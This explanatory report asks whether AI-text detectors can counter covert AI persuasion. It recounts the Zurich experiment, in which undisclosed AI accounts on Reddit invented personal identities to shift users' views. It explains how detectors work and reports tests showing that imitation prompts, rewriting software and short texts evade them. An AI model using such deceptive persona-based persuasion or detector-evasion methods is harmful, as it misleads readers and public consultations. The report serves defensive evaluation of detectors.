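# Can AI-text detectors protect people from covert AI persuasion?

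## Covert AI persuasion and the part a text detector could play

An AI-text detector is software that estimates from the words alone whether a language model wrote a passage. It needs no help from the company that made the model. The detector gives each text a score, and a person or an automatic rule decides what to do about texts that score high.

People who run online platforms, newspaper comment desks and public consultations have to decide how far to rely on such scores. They are worried about covert AI persuasion, in which someone presents AI-written text as a person's own words in order to change what readers believe or do. A false alarm may exclude a genuine contributor, while a missed detection lets AI-written text pass as a citizen's. The decision depends on how often each mistake happens and on whether AI authorship is what the operator needs to know.

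### The undisclosed commenters on r/changemyview

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran AI-written accounts on r/changemyview, a Reddit community of almost four million users. Members post an opinion for others to argue against, and award a "delta" to commenters who shift their view. The community forbids undisclosed AI content, but the researchers didn't tell the members or the volunteer moderators what they were doing.

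*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the team's anonymous draft, describes the method. The team randomly assigned each post one of three kinds of reply. For a generic reply, the model saw only the post. For a personalised reply, another model first read the author's last 100 posts and comments and guessed the author's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics. "Community aligned" replies came from a model the team had trained further on comments that had earned deltas. For every post, the software drafted 16 candidates, a model chose one by knockout tournament, and an account published it after a random delay centred on 15 minutes. A researcher checked each comment for harmful content.

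Personalised replies earned a delta 18% of the time, generic replies 17% and community-aligned replies 9%, compared with 3% for ordinary human comments. According to the team, no member said during the four months that they suspected AI had written the replies.

The large gap between 3% and 18% rests on a loose comparison. Posts were randomly assigned a type of AI reply, while the human figure comes from observing whoever happened to comment. The team replied to 1,061 posts but analysed only 478, because the rest had since disappeared. Critics in *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person*, an article in the University of Melbourne's Pursuit, added that the design had no controls for other bots and trolls in the same threads. A delta is also a public concession made on the spot, and nobody checked later whether it lasted. Every AI account hid that it was AI, so the experiment cannot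 show how much the deception contributed.

404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reported that the AI accounts had posed as a male survivor of statutory rape, a domestic violence shelter worker and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, analysed the 1,532 comments that the moderators later released. The account claimed an identity in the first person in 43% of the comments, and 65% appealed to personal experience. A language model coded the comments, and the two researchers checked samples by hand.

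The experiment came to light because the researchers disclosed it to the moderators in March 2025, after it had ended. The moderators told the members on 26 April. Reddit's automated spam filters had done better than the readers, eventually shadowbanning 21 of the 34 accounts, which hid their posts from everyone else, according to Administrata's copy of the 404 Media story.

In their announcement (AI Incident Database, *META*, 2025), the moderators objected to the lack of consent and to the profiling. They also objected that the researchers had switched from the values-based arguments approved by the university's ethics commission to personalised ones without consulting it again. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* showed that the instructions to the profiling model falsely stated that the users had given informed consent.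 The ethics commission had advised the team to follow the platform's rules and to inform participants as far as possible, but its advice was not binding.

The researchers argued that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible and that the question was important enough to justify breaking the rules. Sara Gilbert, a researcher at Cornell University, saw damage to the community and asked whether people would still trust that they were not arguing with bots, in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). The university gave the principal investigator a formal warning. The team apologised and promised not to publish and to stop using the data, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*.

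### How persuasive AI text is

Controlled experiments give firmer numbers than the Reddit episode. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared how well leading models and several groups of people, including 56 elite debaters, persuaded others in written conversations about British policy. The debaters shifted their partners' agreement by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and the AI shifted it by 4.6 points more. Most of the AI's advantage seems to come from writing more. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the team limited the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had trained against it for eight hours.

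That limit matters for covert persuasion because an account posing as a person in a live chat would give itself away by producing 300 words in under a second. A forum allows longer, slower replies. The Zurich comments had a median length of 226 words, and a 15-minute delay looked natural there. Even the slowed-down AI was as persuasive as a coached champion, and an operator can run it on any number of accounts unless the platform stops them.

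Earlier evidence showed AI to be less persuasive. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants and found no overall difference in persuasiveness between AI and humans. The studies' results varied widely, and most tested models that are now several generations old. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested newer models and found that conversations with them shifted political attitudes more than standard campaign advertisements did.

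AI can also persuade people to act. In the second of two experiments reported in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), AI raised the share of participants who signed a real petition by 19.7 percentage points. The versions of the AI that changed attitudes most were not the ones that gathered the most signatures, so studies that measure only opinions are poor predictors of what people will do.

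All these researchers paid participants for their attention, and people are rarely so attentive outside a survey. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 people a general-purpose chatbot for everyday use. For some of them, the chatbot subtly argued against their view of universal basic income whenever a conversation offered an opening. After eight weeks, their views had moved by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to about one percentage point of support on a yes-or-no question. A single openly persuasive conversation, given to a comparison group at the end, moved views by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. Four in ten people in the stealth group never encountered the topic. Effects also fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect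 had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9.

None of this settles what is achieved by a real campaign, in which one operator directs many posts or accounts and hides the connection. OpenAI and X have exposed such campaigns, but exposing them does not show how much they influenced readers. Oda, Makovi and colleagues (2026) found in *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots* that symbolic awards from bots did not make Reddit users more active, but warned that schemes that simulate human conversation might work differently. The survey figures are probably too high for someone who scrolls past a comment. They could also be too low for a campaign, because they come from one conversation with one partner and leave out the impression of hearing from many people.

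### Fake support without a false statement

The number of people making a case affects how persuasive it is. *Is Two Better than One?* (2019) cites an experiment in which people who heard three compelling arguments from three speakers were more persuaded than people who heard the same number from one speaker. When the arguments were weak, extra speakers made them less persuasive. An operator with a decent case therefore gains by spreading it across several invented people.

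Suppose a county asks residents about a proposed solar farm and receives 400 letters regretting the loss of farmland, all produced by one operator. A fact-checker would have nothing to correct, because the farmland would be lost and regret is an opinion. The letters deceive the county by implying that 400 residents cared enough to write. Because the deception is about who wrote the letters, the evidence to look for is authorship rather than errors in what they say about the solar farm.

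SEJ's *Ohio Grapples With Fake Comments On Clean Energy* (2026) reports that officials in several parts of the United States have already received large numbers of seemingly fake comments against renewable energy. Fake comments aren't necessarily written by AI, however.

In principle, a fake crowd of commenters should not easily fool US federal agencies. Marcum and Paine, former federal officials who read and answered public comments, point out in *How Many Comments is a Lot?* (2026) that the law does not require an agency to consider how many comments it receives. The substance of the distinct arguments is what counts. But they acknowledge that high totals attract press coverage and are a rough measure of support. A fake crowd can therefore mislead an official or a journalist without changing any resident's mind.

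### Authorship, concealment and manipulation

Someone who looks at a suspicious letter usually wants to know whether an AI wrote it, whether the author is hiding that, and whether the letter is manipulative. These questions often have different answers.

A resident who writes English as a second language might ask a chatbot to polish her objection to the solar farm, then sign it with her own name. An AI wrote many of the words, and she may not think to mention it, but she deceives nobody about whose opinion it is. A troll farm worker who types forty comments by hand under forty names is manipulating readers, but the comments contain no AI text to detect. The Zurich accounts are such a clear case of covert AI persuasion because they combined AI authorship with concealment and invented life stories.

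A detector assesses only whether an AI wrote the text. To judge whether the AI's role was concealed, an operator has to know what the author told readers and what the venue's rules required. Judging manipulation requires evidence of purpose, false identity or hidden coordination. AI text can also persuade without concealment. In an experiment with 955 participants, a chatbot's arguments weakened conspiracy beliefs whether or not people recognised it as an AI, according to PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies*.

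A text detector doesn't help readers who already know they are talking to a chatbot. Participants in the universal basic income experiment knew this from the start, but they didn't know that the chatbot had been instructed to change their minds. Even a perfect detector would only have shown that AI wrote the replies. Velez and colleagues suggest that independent auditors could check for hidden persuasion by asking a chatbot the same questions over time and looking for a political shift in its answers.

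Platforms can also use other evidence. Account evidence, such as posting times and links between profiles, can reveal that one operator controls many seemingly unrelated accounts. A watermark is a statistical pattern that an AI provider puts into its model's word choices and can later test for with a secret key. Signed content carries a cryptographic signature that shows who issued it and whether anyone has changed it since. Author verification checks that a real and distinct person stands behind a contribution, whatever tools that person used to write it.

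### How to measure a detector's mistakes

Imagine that the county receives 1,000 letters and that an AI wrote 100 of them. The base rate, the share of all texts that really are of the kind sought, is then 10%. The county runs every letter through a detector, with these invented results:

| | Flagged as AI | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| AI-written | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Human-written | 45 | 855 | 900 |
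| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

The detection rate is the share of AI-written texts that the detector flags, here 90 out of 100, or 90%. The false positive rate is the share of human-written texts that it wrongly flags, here 45 out of 900, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged texts that are AI-written, here 90 out of 135, or 67%. This detector classifies 94.5% of the letters correctly, but a third of the letters it flags were written by people.

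The threshold is the score above which the detector flags a text. If the county raises it, the detector flags fewer human-written letters but misses more AI-written ones. For example, it might now flag 70 of the AI-written letters and 9 of the human ones. Precision would rise to 89%, but 30 AI-written letters would get through, up from 10. A detection rate therefore means little unless the seller also gives the false positive rate at the same threshold.

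Precision also depends on what the county is looking for. Suppose 60 of the 90 flagged AI-written letters came from residents who had used a chatbot to tidy up their own opinions, and only 30 came from a covert campaign. Of all 135 flagged letters, 67% would be AI-written, but only 22% would be covert persuasion. Even if the detector stopped flagging the 45 human-written letters, the share from the covert campaign would rise only to a third.

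## How detectors work and how accurate they are on unaltered text

The county detector's 90% detection rate and 5% false positive rate were made up. A real detector's rates depend heavily on how it works. Statistical detectors calculate how predictable a text is to a language model. Trained classifiers are neural networks trained on many labelled texts to tell AI writing from human writing. The best commercial detectors are trained classifiers, and they now make very few mistakes on ordinary AI text of a few hundred words. They miss more AI text when it is very short or when someone has asked the AI to write like a particular author.

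### Measuring how predictable a text is

A language model writes by predicting the next token, a unit of text about three quarters of an English word long. The model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, then the software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. In an example from *Glimpse* (2024), a paper on detecting the output of commercial models, the model gives "Joe" a probability of 0.37, "Biden" 0.24 and "Donald" 0.11 after the word "President".

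A detector can run the same calculation on a finished text. It feeds the text to a language model and records the probability the model gives each token, based on the tokens before it. AI-written text tends to consist of high-probability tokens. People choose words to express what they mean, and the model often gives those words low probabilities.

Multiplying hundreds of probabilities gives an unmanageably small number, so detectors add up logarithms. The log-likelihood of a text is the sum of the logarithms of its tokens' probabilities. It is negative, and it lies closer to zero when the text is more predictable. Dividing it by the number of tokens, *n*, and dropping the minus sign gives the log-perplexity:

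log-perplexity = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ) ÷ n

Perplexity is the number *e* (about 2.718) raised to that power. A perplexity of 4 means that each token was, on average, as surprising as a random pick from four equally likely tokens.

Suppose one of the county's letters contains the sentence "The county should protect farmland", and each word counts as one token. The detector takes "The" as given and scores the other four words. To keep the arithmetic short, the model in this example allows only three words at each step, with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. It gives "county", "should" and "farmland" a probability of 0.6 each, and "protect" 0.3. The log-likelihood is −0.511 − 0.511 − 1.204 − 0.511 = −2.737. Dividing by −4 gives a log-perplexity of 0.684, which is a perplexity of about 2. If the sentence were "The county should cherish topsoil", with a probability of 0.1 for each of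 the last two words, the log-perplexity would be 1.407 and the perplexity about 4.

The simplest statistical detectors flag every text whose average log-likelihood is above a threshold. They can miss AI text because some topics are surprising whoever writes about them. Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024) call this the capybara problem in *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*. They asked GPT-4 for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. A detector is given the answer without the request, so the combination of "capybara" and "astrophysics" looks very unlikely. The passage's perplexity was above the average for human writing, so a simple perplexity detector would have passed it as human.

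One remedy is to compare each word with the alternatives at the same point in the text. Bao, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Fast-DetectGPT*, calculate the log-likelihood that the text would have had if someone had drawn each word at random from the model's own predictions. They subtract this expected value from the actual log-likelihood and divide by the standard deviation, which measures how much such random draws vary:

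score = (log-likelihood − expected log-likelihood) ÷ standard deviation

In the farmland sentence, the expected value for each word is 0.6 × (−0.511) + 0.3 × (−1.204) + 0.1 × (−2.303) = −0.898, or −3.592 for all four words. The standard deviation for the four words together is 1.123. "The county should protect farmland" therefore scores (−2.737 + 3.592) ÷ 1.123, or about 0.8, and the "topsoil" version scores about −1.8. A score of zero means the words are about as likely as random draws from the model's predictions. A high score means the writer kept choosing the most likely words.

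Statistical detectors need long texts because each word provides only weak evidence, and four words are far too few. If a text continued the farmland sentence's pattern for 64 words, the top of the fraction would be sixteen times as large but the standard deviation only four times as large, so the score would rise from 0.8 to about 3. In Bao and colleagues' tests, AI-written passages typically scored about 3 and human passages scored close to zero.

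Fast-DetectGPT is named after DetectGPT, an earlier detector that scored about a hundred slightly altered copies of each text. Fast-DetectGPT reads the text only once, and it was 340 times faster. It detected 87% of stories written by ChatGPT with a false positive rate of 1%. It detected 89% of stories written by the stronger GPT-4, but only with a false positive rate of almost 10%.

Binoculars, the detector that Hans and colleagues built, deals with surprising topics by using two closely related language models. It divides the text's log-perplexity under one model by a log-cross-perplexity, which measures how surprising that model would find the words that the other model predicts:

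Binoculars score = log-perplexity ÷ log-cross-perplexity

An odd topic raises both numbers, so dividing one by the other largely cancels its effect. Suppose that at each step in the farmland sentence, a second model gives the three possible words probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The log-cross-perplexity is then 0.5 × 0.511 + 0.3 × 1.204 + 0.2 × 2.303 = 1.077. The farmland sentence scores 0.684 ÷ 1.077 = 0.64, and the topsoil sentence scores 1.31. Binoculars flags text as AI-written if it scores below 0.901, so it would flag the farmland sentence but not the topsoil sentence. It correctly flagged the capybara passage, which scored 0.73.

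In the researchers' tests on news, creative writing and student essays, Binoculars detected more than 90% of ChatGPT's texts at a false positive rate of 0.01%. But it misclassified some human texts that language models have memorised, including the US Constitution, which scored 0.76. Of the eleven famous texts they tested, three fell on the AI side of the threshold. A resident's letter that quotes a well-known law at length could also be misclassified.

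Statistical detectors work best when they calculate probabilities with the model that wrote the text. But a platform rarely knows which model that was, and the makers of commercial models don't normally reveal all of the probabilities. Detectors therefore either use a smaller, freely available model, which may be a poor match for newer systems, or estimate the missing probabilities, as *Glimpse* does. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) compared seven detectors and ranked both Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars below three commercial products, Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai.

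### Training a classifier on examples

To train a classifier, developers collect texts whose authorship they know and label each one as human or AI. They don't have to decide in advance what makes AI text recognisable. A neural network gives each text a score between 0 and 1, and the training software adjusts the network's internal settings to bring the score closer to the correct label. Over many examples, the network picks up patterns that separate the two groups. Nobody writes these patterns down, so if the letter gets a high score, the county can't tell its author why.

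In *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier*, Emi and Spero (2024) describe how their company trained Pangram. They gathered about 28 million human documents from 2021 or earlier, before AI text was common, and set four million aside for testing. They had language models write a "mirror" of each human text they used. The mirror of a restaurant review, for instance, was an AI-written review of the same restaurant with the same star rating and about the same length. Without mirrors, the network might learn to identify AI text by its length or topic, and would then fail when those changed. They also removed phrases such as "Sure, here is an essay", which would have made the AI texts too easy to identify.

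Adding more randomly chosen texts soon stopped helping, because most were so easy that the network learned nothing more from them. Accuracy never got above 98%, even with a million examples. The developers then turned to hard-negative mining, which means finding human texts ("negatives") that the detector wrongly flags and training on them. They trained the network on about 360,000 examples, then ran it on the large pool of human documents and collected its false alarms. They added up to 10,000 of these per type of text to the training set, together with a new AI mirror of each, and trained the network again. Without the mirrors, the network could learn to label everything that resembled the difficult human texts as human. The developers repeated the process until the detector stopped improving.

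Emi and Spero report that mining reduced the false positive rate from 2.29% to 0.02% on the held-out texts and from 5.34% to 0.05% on Wikipedia articles. These are the company's own 2024 figures, but independent tests have since also found very low false positive rates.

GPTZero's first version used perplexity and "burstiness", the variation in perplexity across a text. By January 2026, the detector was a neural network trained on human and AI texts, according to *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026).

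A classifier is most reliable on text like its training data, so it can become less accurate as language models change. OpenAI trained an open-source detector called RoBERTa on the output of its 2019 model GPT-2. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, found that it did little better than chance on text from 2025 models in most types of writing. At a threshold of 0.5, it flagged 95% of the human passages as AI-written.

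A detector can be much more accurate on one model's text than on another's, even if its maker updates it. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) tested Pangram on scientific abstracts. Pangram wrongly flagged only 1 of 5,000 human abstracts, but the share of AI-rewritten abstracts it missed depended strongly on which model version had rewritten them.

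However, new models don't always defeat existing detectors. GPTZero claims on its *AI Detection* page that its detector often recognises new models without an update. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), a small independent study, provides some support for this. It tested Pangram and GPTZero on 200 human texts and 200 texts from GPT-5.3, Gemini 3 and Claude Haiku 4.5, and neither detector made a mistake. The AI texts came from a simple prompt that supplied the first four words of a human text. Since success on one model doesn't guarantee success on the next, operators who rely on a detector should retest it when widely used models change.

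Trained classifiers have improved a great deal since 2023. OpenAI's *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023) reported that the classifier it released that January detected 26% of AI-written texts and wrongly flagged 9% of human ones in the company's own test. At those rates, the county would have flagged 26 of its 100 AI-written letters and 81 of its 900 human ones. OpenAI warned that the classifier was very unreliable on texts below 1,000 characters, and withdrew it that July because of its low accuracy. Its results are weak evidence of how well today's detectors work.

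Leading general-purpose models can now also detect AI text when asked to judge who wrote it. *Frontier models need only one text* (November 2026) found that the best closed models matched trained detectors overall and almost never flagged human writing. The researchers measured false positives on 9,687 English documents that they were confident people had written. Sol, one of the newer models, cost 27 dollars per 1,000 documents at standard prices, compared with 376 dollars for Pangram 4.1.

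### Plain prompts and imitation

Two independent tests show in more detail what commercial detectors can do. In the more recent one, the research organisation Epoch AI tested the versions of Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai available in June 2026.

The human texts were 495 passages of about 500 words each by 99 well-known writers, divided equally among blogs, fiction and scientific papers. An AI coding agent selected the writers and copied five passages by each from archived sources. AI is very unlikely to have written any of the passages, because they all date from before 2022 and ChatGPT came out in November 2022.

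Epoch AI then had Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each write two passages per author. For the first, the model read the author's five passages and wrote a new piece in the same style on a subject it chose. For the second, the same model received only a basic request for a text on that subject, such as "Write a short story about a lost dog". This produced 297 imitations and 297 plainly prompted passages. Because their subjects matched, a difference in topic cannot explain why detectors missed more of the imitations. The team removed titles and headings, which might have revealed which passages were written by AI.

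It used each detector's default verdict and counted an AI passage as detected only if the verdict was a clear "AI". The results were:

| | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Human passages wrongly flagged, of 495 | 0 (0%) | 0 (0%) | 19 (4%) |
| Plainly prompted AI passages missed, of 297 | 0 (0%) | 2 (1%) | 1 (0.3%) |
| Imitations missed, of 297 | 30 (10%) | 32 (11%) | 53 (18%) |
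| Blog imitations missed, of 99 | 4 | 6 | 19 |
| Fiction imitations missed, of 99 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Scientific imitations missed, of 99 | 25 | 24 | 29 |

The detectors recognised almost everything a model wrote in response to a plain request. Pangram and GPTZero produced no false positives, although 495 passages are too few to rule out a small false positive rate. Originality.ai wrongly flagged 19 human passages, 16 of which were fiction.

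Imitation fooled the detectors much more often, especially in scientific writing. Pangram missed 16 of the 33 scientific passages in which Gemini imitated an author, but only 4 of the 33 by Claude. GPTZero also did worst on Gemini's scientific passages, missing 12 of 33, while Originality.ai missed 13 of the 33 by GPT-5.5. The groups are small, so the exact miss rates are uncertain, but scientific writing was the hardest genre for all three detectors. Perhaps its conventions leave authors less room for a personal style, so good human and AI versions resemble each other.

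Some of the misses were "Mixed" verdicts, which Pangram and GPTZero return when a document seems to be part human and part AI. If Epoch AI had counted these as detections, Pangram would have missed 6% of the imitations and GPTZero 9%. Neither detector gave any human passage a "Mixed" verdict, so counting them would have added no false positives in this test.

Imitation takes little effort. An operator who wanted to invent residents could paste five real letters into a chatbot and ask for another in the same style. Epoch AI imitated only published writers, so it is unknown whether this would work as well for letters as for scientific papers. Of the texts it tested, blogs are probably the closest to letters and online comments. Pangram missed 4% of the blog imitations, GPTZero 6% and Originality.ai 19%. The test didn't include texts that people had edited by hand or put through rewriting software.

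### Text length and the choice of threshold

Epoch AI used passages of about the same length and accepted each detector's default settings. Jabarian and Imas, economists at the University of Chicago, varied both. They took 1,992 human passages written before 2020 from six public datasets: 1,000 excerpts from novels, 300 news articles, 200 blog posts, 200 Amazon reviews, 192 résumés and 100 restaurant reviews. GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each wrote 1,992 passages on the same topics and of similar length. For each passage, Jabarian and Imas gave the model a topic and a word count and asked for clear, "human-like" writing.

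The researchers ran all the passages through the same three commercial detectors, in their 2025 versions, and through the old RoBERTa detector. Each company's scores follow a different scale, so to compare the detectors, the researchers chose the threshold that gave each one the largest gap between its detection rate and its false positive rate in each genre. For each detector and range of lengths, the table shows the false positive rate in the worst genre and the miss rate for the worst combination of genre and AI model.

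| | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| **Human passages wrongly flagged** | | | |
| Reviews, about 80 to 130 words | 0.8% | 2.4% | 2.2% |
| Blogs and news, about 200 to 460 words | 0.1% | 1.0% | 0.3% |
| Résumés and novels, about 800 to 1,000 words | 0.0% | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| **AI passages missed** | | | |
| Reviews, about 80 to 130 words | 2.0% | 7.0% | 4.5% |
| Blogs and news, about 200 to 460 words | 1.0% | 4.5% | 2.1% |
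| Résumés and novels, about 800 to 1,000 words | 0.0% | 3.2% | 0.6% |

All three detectors made fewer mistakes on longer texts. Among passages of under 50 words (160 from people and 160 from each AI model), Pangram wrongly flagged at most 2.5% of the human passages in any genre, and GPTZero at most 3.3%. In reviews and blog posts of this length, Pangram missed up to 7% of the AI passages and GPTZero up to 20%. Both did worse on very short news texts, but there seem to have been only nine of these per model, so one mistake changed the rate by 11 percentage points. Originality.ai rejected some of the passages as too short.

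These figures somewhat overstate the detectors' accuracy, because the researchers chose the thresholds using the same passages they tested the detectors on. An operator would have to set a threshold before knowing which passages were written by AI. For novels, the best threshold for Originality.ai was 0.003, which nobody would pick without first seeing the scores. With a threshold of 0.5 for all genres, Originality.ai missed 3% to 37% of the AI passages, depending on which model had written them. At the same threshold, Pangram missed 1% to 3% and GPTZero missed 0.3% to 3%.

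Jabarian and Imas argue that an institution should start from the rate of false accusations it can accept, which they call a policy cap. If the county decides that a detector may flag no more than 0.5% of human letters, it can find the lowest threshold that keeps each detector within that limit and then compare how much AI text each one misses. This comparison works even when the detectors use different scoring scales.

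With the false positive rate capped at 0.5%, Pangram missed between 0.1% and 0.4% of the AI passages, depending on the model. Originality.ai missed between 0.8% and 23%, and its false positive rate was slightly over the cap, at 0.55%. GPTZero could meet the cap only by flagging nothing. It had scored about 14 of the 1,992 human passages so high that raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 left its false positive rate at 0.71%. When the researchers relaxed the cap to 1%, GPTZero missed between 0.2% and 3% of the AI passages. A small difference in the false positive rate an institution tolerates can therefore determine whether a detector is usable.

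Pangram was the only detector that met the 0.5% cap and still caught nearly all of the AI text. This is a strong result, but the test may have been easier than a real consultation. The human passages came from public datasets, and Emi and Spero acknowledge that companies probably train their detectors on such datasets. If a detector was trained on some of these passages, labeled as human, its false positive rate would be lower on this test than on new letters. Some of the AI passages were also easy to spot. One example in the paper's appendix is Claude Sonnet 4's refusal to write a hurtful joke, which a campaign would be unlikely to send to the county.

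Jabarian and Imas expect their ranking to change as AI models, detectors and evasion tools develop. Epoch AI's 2026 results for Originality.ai already differ from theirs. In 2025, the detector's main weakness at a threshold of 0.5 was that it missed AI text, and it wrongly flagged only 0.1% of human passages. In 2026, at its default setting, it missed almost no plainly prompted AI text but wrongly flagged 4% of human passages. The detector's version, the threshold, the genres and the AI models all differed between the two tests, so we can't tell which of these explains the different results.

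### How to read an accuracy claim

Companies that sell detectors usually advertise a single high accuracy figure. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) lists several of these claims, including Pangram's 99.98% accuracy on AI-generated text and GPTZero's 99.76% average accuracy with a 0.08% false positive rate. A third figure, 99.39%, comes from *GPTZero*, a paper by the company's own team (Adam, Cui and colleagues, 2026).

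Accuracy is the share of all texts that a detector classifies correctly, so it depends on the mix of texts in the test. If 1% of a platform's comments are AI-written, a detector that never flags anything is 99% accurate. Accuracy "on AI-generated text" is the detection rate, which doesn't depend on the mix, but a detector could score 100% by flagging everything. The detection rate therefore needs to be reported with the false positive rate, and both should be measured at the threshold the operator will use.

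Researchers often report the area under the curve, or AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen AI text scores higher than a randomly chosen human text. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. AUROC is useful for comparing methods, but it averages over all thresholds, including ones that would flag half of the human texts. In the Chicago test, GPTZero's AUROC was at least 0.96 in every genre, yet it couldn't detect any AI text under the 0.5% cap on false positives. Hans and colleagues also found that AUROC was often a poor guide to how much AI text a detector catches when its false positive rate has to stay below 1%.

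The false positive rate also depends on what counts as a flag. GPTZero labels each text "AI", "Mixed" or "Human", with low, medium or high confidence. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found very few false positives when only the "AI" label counted. When the researchers also counted "Mixed" labels and accepted lower confidence, the false positive rate rose about tenfold. A moderator who treats "Mixed" results as suspicious therefore cannot rely on a false positive rate that the company measured for "AI" labels alone.

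Accuracy also depends on which texts the testers use and how they produce the AI text. A result for 1,000-word novel excerpts is weak evidence of how well a detector handles 80-word comments, and a detector that does well on blogs may miss a quarter of imitated scientific prose. AI text is easier to detect when it comes from a one-line request to a chatbot than when the user supplies samples to imitate or runs the result through rewriting software. In the Chicago test, GPTZero missed between 26% and 77% of AI passages rewritten by such software, depending on the genre and the model, while Pangram missed at most 5%.

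A claim about a detector's accuracy should name the detector's exact version and the AI models that wrote the test texts. GPTZero complains that academic papers often treat detectors as if they never changed. It cites a study whose readers had to search the published code to find out which version the researchers had used. The complaint is fair, although the company has an interest in making old, unfavourable results look outdated. It also applies to favourable results, which a later version may not reproduce.

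It also helps to know who ran a test and who paid for it. Emi and Spero sell Pangram, which came first in their 2024 comparison, while GPTZero missed 10% of the AI texts and Originality.ai wrongly flagged 9% of the human ones. Pangram also came first in the Chicago test, but there GPTZero missed far fewer AI texts and Originality.ai wrongly flagged far fewer human ones. The detectors may have improved between the tests, and the texts were different, so the gap doesn't prove that the company's test was unfair. Jabarian and Imas declared no conflicts of interest, though Jabarian received funding from his university and from a Google research programme. The two tests together are better evidence for Pangram's first place than the company's test alone.

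A claim that includes all of this could be that, in Epoch AI's results, Pangram 3.3.2 at its default setting detected all 99 plainly prompted blog passages of about 500 words by Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and flagged none of 165 human blog passages. The county would still have to consider how closely its letters resemble those blog posts.

The county could also measure the detector's error rates on its own kind of text. Most councils have letters on file from consultations held before ChatGPT existed, and can be fairly confident that people wrote them. The county could ask several current AI models to write letters on the same subjects and of the same length, some from a plain request and some in imitation of real letters. It would then use half of the collection to choose a threshold and count the detector's mistakes on the other half. It could repeat the test whenever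 the detector or the popular AI models change.

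## Testing detectors on short, rewritten and imitative text

Researchers usually test detectors on passages of several hundred words that a model wrote in response to a plain request. A covert campaign instead produces short, informal posts and comments that take a side on a disputed subject. To avoid notice, its operator may have a model imitate real users or put the output through rewriting software. *CrisisFake* (2026), a study of posts about disasters, warns that a detector can succeed on essays or news and still fail on short posts, where the statistical cues it uses may be weak or even reversed.

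The county would face this problem if it accepted comments through a web form as well as by letter. Many of the web comments would be only a sentence or two long, and a detector that did well on the letters might do badly on them.

### Short text

Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, tested Binoculars and two simpler statistical detectors on human passages from Wikipedia, news stories and Amazon reviews, and on AI passages by two small open models. For each length from 10 to 200 tokens, they set a threshold that would flag about 5% of human passages. They also tried setting the threshold once, on 200-token passages, and applying it to shorter ones. These are the results for Binoculars:

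| Length in tokens | AI passages detected, using a threshold set for that length | Human passages wrongly flagged, using the 200-token threshold |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 11% | 29% |
| 20 | 13% | 24% |
| 50 | 22% | 17% |
| 100 | 29% | 19% |
| 200 | 59% | 7% |

The false positives increase because the detector averages over a text's tokens. An average of 10 numbers varies more from text to text than an average of 200, so more short human passages cross the threshold by chance. Janga and Zhan worked out how fast the false positive rate rises if human texts have the same average score at every length:

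false positive rate at length n = 1 − Φ(z × √(n ÷ n₀))

Here n₀ is the length for which the operator set the threshold, and Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below x. The value of z depends on the intended false positive rate, and is 2.326 for a rate of 1%. Suppose the county sets its threshold for a 1% rate on 200-token letters and applies it to 50-token comments. The square root is then 0.5, and the formula gives a false positive rate of 1 − Φ(1.163), or about 12%, instead of the intended 1%.

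Some detectors make the opposite error. A language model has little context for the first words of a text and assigns them low probabilities, so a short passage looks more human to a detector that simply averages log-likelihoods. With the 200-token threshold, this detector flagged only 1% of 10-token human passages. But it was useless at that length, because even with a threshold set for 10 tokens, it detected only 4% of the AI passages, slightly less than the share of human passages it flagged.

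Janga and Zhan propose a separate threshold for each range of lengths and a verdict of "not enough text" wherever the detection rate is too low. If an operator required a detection rate of at least 50%, Binoculars could give verdicts only on the 200-token passages. If the operator required 80%, none of the three detectors could give a verdict at any length tested.

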